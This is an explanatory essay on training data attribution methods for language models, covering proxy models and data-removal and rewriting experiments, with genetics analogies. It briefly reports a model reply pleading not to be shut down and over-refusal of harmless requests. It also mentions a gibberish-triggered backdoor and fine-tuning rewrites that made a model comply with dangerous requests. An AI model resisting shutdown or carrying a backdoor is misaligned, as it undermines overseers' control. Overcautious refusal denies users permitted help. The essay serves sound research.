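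Schoenegger and Roth (2026) compared 12 methods in *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods*. Four use gradients, one of them with a curvature correction. Three use the model's internal activations or attention patterns, two use embeddings from a separate model (numerical summaries of text), and three count shared words. The researchers fine-tuned seven language models, with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, on each of five datasets, covering general instructions, maths, code, reading comprehension and fact tracing. They compared the methods on 1,000 random documents for each of the 35 resulting models.

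One test uses one method's scores to predict which of two random documents another method ranks higher. Guessing would be right 50% of the time. Accuracy was consistently above 75% only for methods that use the same kind of information. Among methods that use different kinds, only those based on shared words and those based on embeddings predicted each other's rankings with more than 65% accuracy. Rankings from gradients and from embeddings were almost uncorrelated. The pattern of agreement was similar across models and datasets.

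Schoenegger and Roth also read the documents that four of the methods treated as most similar. BM25, the keyword-search formula, often matched documents because they shared a prompt template. The other three more often matched documents that contained the same kind of response. They sometimes grouped refusals of unsafe requests with statements of the model's knowledge cutoff date, although the subjects were unrelated.

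Gradient methods with and without the curvature correction predicted each other's pairwise comparisons well, yet the average correlation between their full rankings was negligible. Schoenegger and Roth infer that methods can agree on which of two documents matters more without agreeing on the whole ranking. They suggest this could explain why quite different methods often do equally well on practical tasks.

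Another possible explanation is that the pairwise test fits a separate regression for each query, and that regression can reverse the order. Two rankings that agree on 75% of random pairs have a Kendall's τ (a rank correlation based on pairs) of 2 × 0.75 − 1 = 0.5. But if τ is 0.5 for one query and −0.5 for another, the average is 0, even though the test is right 75% of the time for both. Someone who replaced one method with the other wouldn't know which rankings to reverse.

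Schoenegger and Roth conclude that methods of the same kind are partly interchangeable but methods of different kinds are not reliable substitutes. The second conclusion is better supported. It doesn't show which method is right, because they didn't check any of the rankings by retraining. Some methods may be wrong, or they may measure different things, as genome scans and burden tests do when they rank genes differently. Schoenegger and Roth also warn that, because methods disagree, researchers could pick whichever one supports the claim they prefer about the data. Choosing the method before seeing any rankings would reduce that risk.

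### Small models as stand-ins

Researchers often study a small "proxy" model in place of a large one. If both train on the same documents, the two main reasons polygenic scores lose accuracy across populations don't apply. Each document is equally common in both training sets, and the same properties occur together. Only the documents' effects can differ, so genetics offers little guidance on how well a proxy should work.

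Khaddaj, Engstrom and Mądry (2025), in *Small-to-Large Generalization*, trained language models of several sizes, from about 40 million to 760 million parameters, on ten datasets. Some datasets came from a single source, such as Wikipedia, while others were chosen by selection algorithms, including one set to pick the text that would hurt performance most. For each model size, they measured the average loss on six test sets, then checked whether the datasets that gave low or high loss at one size did the same at others.

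Results from small proxy models mostly held for larger models. A proxy with 57 million parameters took 175 times less compute to train than the largest model, but the two models' losses were highly correlated across the ten datasets. Proxies could be informative even on multiple-choice tests where they did no better than guessing, because the loss can fall as the right answer becomes more probable, before the model starts to choose it.

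On two question-answering tests, SQuAD and TriviaQA, the relationship weakened for the smallest proxy, which used 370 times less computing. The match between model sizes on individual test questions was also poorer for SQuAD than for HellaSwag, a sentence-completion test. With only ten datasets, a correlation of 0.9 has a 95% confidence interval from about 0.6 to 0.98. Datasets as different as Wikipedia and academic papers should also be easier to rank consistently than two versions of one dataset that differ by a few documents.

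Khaddaj and colleagues tested attribution itself on image classifiers. They computed TRAK scores with small networks and used them to predict how the largest network would respond to training on random subsets of the data. On ImageNet, the linear datamodeling score fell only from 0.21 with the largest network to 0.19 with proxies 1,000 times smaller. On CIFAR-10, it dropped sharply only when the proxies were even smaller than that. But a score of 0.21 corresponds to about 4% of the variance, so even the largest network's own TRAK scores predicted its responses poorly. Khaddaj and colleagues acknowledge that better attribution methods might depend more on model size.

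### From shared words to shared themes

Grosse and colleagues compared individual passages and found striking differences between models of different sizes. The shift in the shutdown example, from passages that shared the reply's words to passages that shared its theme, was typical of larger models. The table describes highly ranked passages for four other queries.

| Query | 810 million parameters | 52 billion parameters |
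|---|---|---|
| Should an AI's "helpfulness" and "harmlessness" modules trade favours? | A comment on parody containing "a race to the bottom", a phrase also in the reply | Advice on designing safe goals for AI agents |
| A word problem about selling clips | A lawsuit about clips that hold up an elevator | A calculation of the average number of friends |
| Binary search code with meaningless variable names | Text that repeats the letters A, B and C | Binary search in another programming language |
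| How is inflation measured? | Economics notes that name the Consumer Price Index | Economics notes that name the Consumer Price Index |

The inflation query is an exception to the pattern. Grosse and colleagues found that for simple facts, the top 100 passages often contained the answer at every model size.

They also translated two queries into Korean and Turkish. In the smallest model, the English passages that most influenced the original queries had almost no influence on the translations, but their influence on the translations grew with model size. This is good evidence that the passages' effects really change with model size, since the passages and the meaning of the queries stayed the same.

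The rest of the evidence is mainly examples, with no count of how many top passages the two models shared. Many of the replies came from an assistant larger than any of the four models in the study, and the smallest model might never have written them. Unusual phrases may be especially hard for that model to predict, which would favour passages that contain the same phrases. Grosse and colleagues aren't sure how far their findings apply to the full-sized assistant.

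### Why averages transfer better than rankings

The two sets of results are compatible, partly because they cover different model sizes. The largest language model that Khaddaj and colleagues trained is smaller than the smallest one that Grosse and colleagues examined. Changes that appear only above a billion parameters would not have shown up in the proxy experiments.

Averaging matters too. Let a document's effect be the average effect of its source, which is the same in both models, plus a part of its own that is unrelated between them. If s is the standard deviation of the source averages and d that of the individual parts, the correlation between the two models is

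s² / (s² + d²) for single documents

s² / (s² + d²/n) for the average effect of n documents from each source

With s = 0.1 and d = 1, the correlation is about 0.01 for single documents and 0.99 for averages of 10,000. A small model could then rank whole datasets almost perfectly while giving almost no information about which documents matter most to the large model. The helpful documents that Khaddaj and colleagues print for SQuAD are consistent with this. At each of three model sizes, these documents include text in a question-and-answer format, such as quizzes and a page about city government.

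Averaging over documents removes differences only if they are unrelated across documents. In the translation experiment, English passages as a group had little influence on Korean queries in the small model and more in the large one. A proxy model that small would therefore probably underestimate how much a whole English dataset helps a large model in Korean.

### Tracing a large model's behaviour with a proxy

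Proxies are therefore more useful for choosing data than for explaining a particular reply. Khaddaj and colleagues used attribution scores from language models with 125 to 760 million parameters to select training text for a 760-million-parameter model. Every selection beat random text on both tests. The benefit held up as the proxies got smaller, until training the proxy took about a quarter of the large model's compute.

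The proxy's top ten could be badly misleading for a particular reply. A team investigating the shutdown reply with the 810-million-parameter model might have concluded that the larger model was repeating phrases. Proxies are more promising for simple facts and behaviours tied to a distinctive cue, such as the gibberish backdoor. They could fail completely for effects like the owl preference, which depended on a shared base model.

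One compromise is to shortlist documents with the proxy and rescore them with the large model. This works better when the two models' scores are more strongly correlated. If both sets of scores follow bell curves and the correlation is 0.7, a shortlist of the proxy's top 1% contains about 73% of the documents in the large model's top 0.01%. With a correlation of 0.3, it contains only about 12%, and rescoring can't recover documents that the shortlist missed. Researchers can estimate the correlation by scoring one random sample of documents with both models. They need a separate estimate for each type of behaviour, because a proxy that works for facts about inflation may not work for a plea to stay switched on.

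## What happens when the attributed data are removed or rewritten?

Two rankings can agree and both be wrong, so researchers have to change the top-ranked items to find out whether a ranking has identified causes. Geneticists can do this in the laboratory, as Claussnitzer and colleagues did when they changed one DNA letter in the *FTO* region of human cells. But experiments on cells can't directly show whether the change affects a person's weight, so geneticists rely mostly on natural experiments and drug trials to study effects on health.

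### From associations to drugs

Mendelian randomisation uses genetic variants to test whether one trait causes another. People with more HDL, the "good" cholesterol, have fewer heart attacks, but they also tend to exercise more and weigh less. Chance largely decides which version of a variant a person inherits, so a variant that raises HDL works a little like a trial that gives some people extra HDL from birth. The estimated effect of HDL is

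(variant's effect on heart attacks) / (variant's effect on HDL)

In *Plasma HDL cholesterol and risk of myocardial infarction* (2012), Voight and colleagues studied a variant that raises carriers' HDL by about 0.14 mmol/L. If HDL protected people as much as earlier comparisons suggested, carriers would have had about 13% lower odds of a heart attack. Their odds ratio was 0.99 (95% confidence interval 0.88 to 1.11), which narrowly rules out a benefit of that size. Several drugs that raise HDL have also failed to prevent heart attacks in large trials.

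The method assumes that the variant affects HDL, that carriers don't differ from other people for unrelated reasons such as ancestry, and that the variant affects heart attacks only through HDL. The last assumption is usually the hardest to defend because many variants affect several traits. For example, a variant that raised both HDL and blood pressure could hide a benefit of HDL. Researchers often combine many variants and check whether they give similar estimates, though this doesn't help if the variants share a side effect.

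Drug development provides a rougher but much larger test. *Refining the impact of genetic evidence on clinical success* (Minikel et al., 2024) found that drug programmes were 2.6 times as likely to get from clinical trials to approval if human genetics linked the drug's target to the disease. The ratio rose with confidence that the right gene had been found, as expected if the genetic evidence is informative. It hardly depended on the size of the variant's effect, so a variant that changes risk only slightly can still point to a useful target.

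Only about one programme in ten succeeds, so most fail even with genetic support. The ratio of 2.6 may also partly reflect what else companies knew about the targets they chose, since they may have understood the genetically supported ones better in other ways. It also doesn't measure the value of genome-wide scans alone, because it includes evidence from rare inherited disorders, for which the ratio was highest (3.7).

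### A fair removal test

Attribution researchers can remove the top-ranked documents, train the model again and measure the behaviour. Removing almost any data changes a model somewhat, so they also need a control:

extra effect = (change without the top-ranked documents) − (change without the control documents)

Researchers should draw the control documents at random, but match them to the top-ranked ones in length, topic and source. Suppose the top-ranked documents for a maths question all come from one maths forum. If removing them harms the model's answer more than removing random web pages does, that may just be because the model has lost part of the forum. Removing other posts of similar length from the same forum would show whether the top-ranked posts matter more than similar ones.

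One run of each kind is rarely enough. If accuracy varies between runs with a standard deviation of 2 percentage points, the difference between two single runs has a standard error of 2.8 points. With 12 runs of each kind, the standard error falls to 0.8 points. *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026) uses 12 runs for each filtering experiment, combining four initialisations with three data orders.

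The amount of data removed or rewritten also matters, so researchers should try several amounts and compare methods at the same amount. In one test, Kowal and colleagues removed all the training examples that belonged to the most influential concepts. The top 20% of concepts covered about 70% of the examples under their method, but about 50% under standard influence functions. Part of their method's advantage in that test may therefore come from removing more data.

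Oji, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Factual Knowledge Transfer with Training Data Interventions*, show how much the dose and the control can matter. They continued training a model trained on English with about 60 billion tokens of Persian, then tested it in Persian on 500 facts with five possible answers each. They chose the sentences to remove by searching for names, not by using attribution scores.

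| Change to the Persian text | Share removed | Accuracy in Persian |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 46.6% |
| Random sentences that name none of the facts' subjects or objects | 7.8% | 47.2% |
| Sentences that name both the subject and object of a fact | 0.6% | 40.0% |
| All sentences that name the subject of a fact | 8.5% | 32.4% |
| No Persian training at all | | 26.0% |

With 500 facts, these percentages have a standard error of about 2 points, so the random removal had no detectable effect. The loss of text therefore can't explain the 14-point drop. Removing only the sentences that name both subject and object would have produced less than half of that drop. When the researchers instead replaced the sentences about each subject with neutral ones that still mentioned the name, accuracy fell further, to 28.0%, so replacement text can evidently have effects of its own.

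### Removing what seems to teach a fact

In *Rewriting History*, Nadkarni, Elazar and colleagues (2025) restarted OLMo 2, an open language model, from saved checkpoints to avoid retraining it from scratch. They looked for facts the model had learned in a particular stretch of training, such as the capital of France. Then they went back to the start of that stretch, replaced every document that mentioned both France and Paris with an unrelated one, and repeated the training five times.

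The model learned fewer of these facts, but its accuracy stayed 31 to 67 percentage points above that of always giving the most common answer. Replacing every document that mentioned *either* name stopped the learning completely. These made up 17–44% of the documents, while those with both names made up 0.5–4.7%. Accuracy on other facts barely changed in either case, so the effect was mostly limited to these facts. Documents that contain both names help to teach a fact, but the model also learns from something else, perhaps earlier documents or chains of related facts.

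For harder multiple-choice questions, Nadkarni and colleagues used search engines to find relevant documents. On a set of science questions, replacing the documents that keyword search ranked highly lowered the 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy from 80.6% to 50.6%. Always choosing the most common answer would score 25.0%.

The 80.6% shows that accuracy can fall even when the training data stay the same. The researchers had selected questions that the original model answered correctly, so its accuracy on them was 100%. Repeating the training with the same starting point and data order gave only 78–90% on the various question sets. Nadkarni and colleagues attribute the drop to small differences in how the graphics processors divide the work. Anyone who compared the altered runs with the original model would have mistaken these 10 to 22 points of noise for an effect of the documents.

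### Removing what the scores pick out

Attribution scores have had their clearest success with grammar. Dai and colleagues, in *Where's the Indirect Evidence?*, trained five models with 67 million parameters on 2.4 million sentences from Wikipedia. For each of 15 grammatical phenomena, they set aside the sentences that contained the construction itself and ranked the rest using influence functions. They then removed the 60,000 highest-ranked sentences, about 2.5% of the text, and retrained the models with the same initialisation and data order.

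Removing these sentences lowered accuracy more than removing random ones of the same length and similar word frequency. This held for every phenomenon in all five models, with an extra drop of 3 to 44 percentage points (median about 12). All the text came from Wikipedia, so the random sentences also matched in source. Dai and colleagues didn't match the topics, but removing the 60,000 sentences that shared the most vocabulary with the test items also lowered accuracy less.

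Scoring and evaluation used separate test items, so the result isn't limited to the items used for the ranking. The influential sentences were also specific to each phenomenon. Removing a phenomenon's own influential sentences lowered accuracy on it by a median of 11.4 points, while removing another phenomenon's lowered it by only 0.3.

The largest drops were mostly in constructions that the models had barely learned. On one of these, the original models scored 31%, below the 50% expected from guessing. Dai and colleagues acknowledge that in such cases the removal may have changed how the models react to the test's sentence templates rather than their knowledge of grammar. That caveat applies less easily to the word "only", where accuracy was 82% before removal and the extra drop was 42 points.

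Smaller removals can also have an effect. Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization*, train one version of a model slightly towards a generated text and another slightly away from it, then rank training passages by how much their loss differs between the two. When they removed the top 20, 50 or 100 passages from a small collection of books and retrained, the loss on the generated text rose more than when they chose the passages with TrackStar or keyword search. But they tested only four texts, and in the retraining test they did not compare these removals with removing random passages.

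### Deleting or rewriting

Results from fine-tuning have been more discouraging. In *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?* (2024), Li, Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned two 7-billion-parameter models on mixtures of harmful and harmless examples, then checked whether the top-ranked example for a harmful reply was also harmful. When half the examples were harmful, influence methods were right at least 82% of the time. When only 20 of 250 were harmful, they were right 10–21% of the time for one model and 0.1–7% for the other, while guessing would be right 8% of the time. Simply comparing the model's internal activations was right at least 96% of the time.

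This is mainly a test of retrieval, because Li and colleagues assumed that the harmful examples were the influential ones. The assumption is reasonable because one model gave harmful replies about 90% of the time after training on the mixture, and less than 1% after training on harmless examples alone. Li and colleagues also retrained models on the examples each method selected, and on two of three datasets, the examples chosen by influence produced worse models than those chosen by activations.

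One explanation Li and colleagues give is that damping cancels out the curvature correction. With λ = 0.1, a direction with curvature 0.001 gets a multiplier of 9.9, almost the same as the 10 it would get with no curvature. But a direction with curvature 1 gets 0.9, so the explanation works only if nearly all the directions that matter are flat. They also observe that harmful and harmless training moved the parameters equally far, and argue that parameter changes are a poor guide to behaviour. This argument is less convincing, because influence functions depend on the direction of a change as well as its size.

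In *From Reweighting to Rewriting*, Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked whether the problem lies in the choice of examples or in what researchers do with them. They studied abstention, where a model declines to answer a question that has no reliable answer, such as "When will AI take over the world?" They fine-tuned four models on 64,000 examples and selected the 1,600 that should support abstention most and the 1,600 that should oppose it most. Then they retrained the models after deleting each set, doubling its weight or rewriting its answers, and did the same with random sets.

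Deleting or doubling the selected examples had weak and inconsistent effects, often no better than doing the same to random examples and sometimes in the wrong direction. Rewriting them worked much better. The table shows how often each model abstained on unanswerable questions after the researchers replaced the selected answers with refusals.

| Model | No change | Random examples rewritten | "Supporting" examples rewritten | "Opposing" examples rewritten |
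|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo2-1B | 35% | 39% | 43% | 49% |
| Qwen3.5-2B | 48% | 48% | 56% | 63% |
| Gemma3-4B | 42% | 47% | 63% | 49% |
| OLMo2-7B | 47% | 50% | 60% | 63% |

The selection clearly helped, since the same refusals had less effect when attached to random questions. Influence scores also chose better examples for rewriting than TRAK or plain gradient comparisons did. But ranking by the size of the score and ignoring its sign worked almost as well, which suggests that the scores mostly found questions relevant to abstention. Rewriting adds 1,600 new refusals to the training data, so it shows where new refusals are effective, not whether the original answers had taught the model when to abstain. Deleting the original examples does test this, and the results don't support the claim that they had.

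A drug can similarly have a large effect through a gene whose natural variants have little effect. Minikel and colleagues found that genetic effect size barely affected whether drugs succeeded, which is a fairly close parallel. In both cases, something with a weak natural effect can be a good place to intervene.

Luo and colleagues repeated the experiment with refusals of dangerous requests in OLMo2-7B. Rewriting again had much larger effects than deletion, but the choice of examples didn't always matter. On one test of harmful requests, replacing the answers in "supporting" examples with statements of compliance lowered the safety score from 0.79 to 0.33, and doing the same to random examples lowered it to 0.35. Rewriting in the safer direction made the model worse at answering harmless requests that merely sound dangerous, with its score falling from 0.52 to 0.25.

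Rewriting can also be much more precise than this and test a single property of the documents. Nadkarni and colleagues swapped only the gender of pronouns in documents that mentioned stereotyped professions. After retraining, the models relied less on stereotypes to identify whom a pronoun referred to.

### When deletion does nothing

If removing the top-ranked documents has no more effect than removing random ones, the scores may be wrong. Researchers can check by planting a known cause and seeing whether the method finds it, though planted causes are easy to find.

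The scores may instead be right about each document, while other documents make up for the ones removed. Berdoz and colleagues cut their books into overlapping passages of 256 tokens, starting a new one every 128 tokens. Deleting one passage therefore leaves all of its text in the passages before and after it.

The number of deleted examples may also be too small to produce a detectable effect. Suppose 10,000 of the 64,000 fine-tuning examples support a behaviour equally. If the attribution scores correctly select 1,600 of them, deleting those removes 16% of the support, while deleting 1,600 random examples removes about 2.5%. Noise could easily hide the difference. But the effect should grow steadily as more examples are changed. Luo and colleagues tried 800, 1,600 and 3,200 examples and found consistent growth for rewriting but not for deletion. That makes too few deletions a less likely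 explanation of their result, though 3,200 examples are still only 5% of the data.

Finally, the behaviour may come from data that the researchers never considered. Dai and colleagues removed about 2.5% of their training set, as did Luo and colleagues, but the results were very different. One plausible reason is that the grammar models learned everything from the text under study, whereas the abstention models had already been trained on vast amounts of other text. Such earlier training could also explain why filtering didn't stop a model from telling users "Your feelings are valid". A null result in fine-tuning is therefore weak evidence about attribution in general. The filtered-corpus test of Sindlinger and colleagues avoids this problem by training from scratch.

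### Choosing what to train on

Attribution has had more success in selecting training data. *DSDM* (Engstrom, Feldmann and Mądry, 2024) used TRAK to estimate how about 217 million passages of web text would affect a model's performance on chosen tasks, then trained models on the passages estimated to help most. On those tasks, models with 125 million parameters matched a larger model trained on randomly chosen text using ten times as much compute. In a broader set of tests, models with up to 1.8 billion parameters, trained on text selected using three tasks, did as well as models trained on randomly chosen text using twice as much compute.

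Selecting text that resembled the tasks often did no better than random selection. Some of the passages Engstrom and colleagues selected looked like nonsense. For a reading-comprehension test, the passages with the worst scores often contained questions and answers, yet training on them gave worse results than training on random text. Someone who judged the ranking by reading its top documents could easily have rejected it, even though it worked.

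Selection may succeed where deletion fails partly because it removes much more data, since keeping the best tenth means deleting the other 90%. Selection also needs the scores to be right only on average. When less data is removed, the benefits can be close to zero. *Influence Functions for Preference Dataset Pruning* (2025) reports that removing the worst 10% of examples improved a model of human preferences by at most 1.5%, which wasn't statistically significant.

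*Optimizing ML Training with Metagradient Descent*, a successor to *DSDM* by some of the same researchers, presents a method that repeatedly adjusts the training set, retrains the model and recalculates the effects. This should help avoid redundant examples. The method greatly improved on earlier ways of selecting data, but the repeated training requires a lot of compute.

### The price of growing a model again

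Unlike human geneticists, attribution researchers are limited mainly by the computation required, which rises steeply with model size. Dai and colleagues trained 270 models to validate their rankings, which took about 5,700 GPU hours, or 21 hours per model. The largest model for which Grosse and colleagues computed influence scores has nearly 800 times as many parameters as those models.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in 2023 that GPT-4 had cost more than $100 million to train. At that price, five runs with the top-ranked documents removed and five with a matched control set removed would cost over $1 billion, and would test only one behaviour and one number of removed documents. Fine-tuning experiments and restarts from a late checkpoint are far cheaper, but neither can test the effect of removing documents used earlier in training.

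*How to sketch a learning algorithm* (2026) proposes predicting the effects of deleting data instead of retraining the model. The method starts with a calculation that takes about as much computation as training the model. After that, each prediction is much faster than retraining. The experiments use microgpt, a tiny language model, so the method's accuracy on large models is unknown. Developers would still need at least a few retraining runs to check its predictions.
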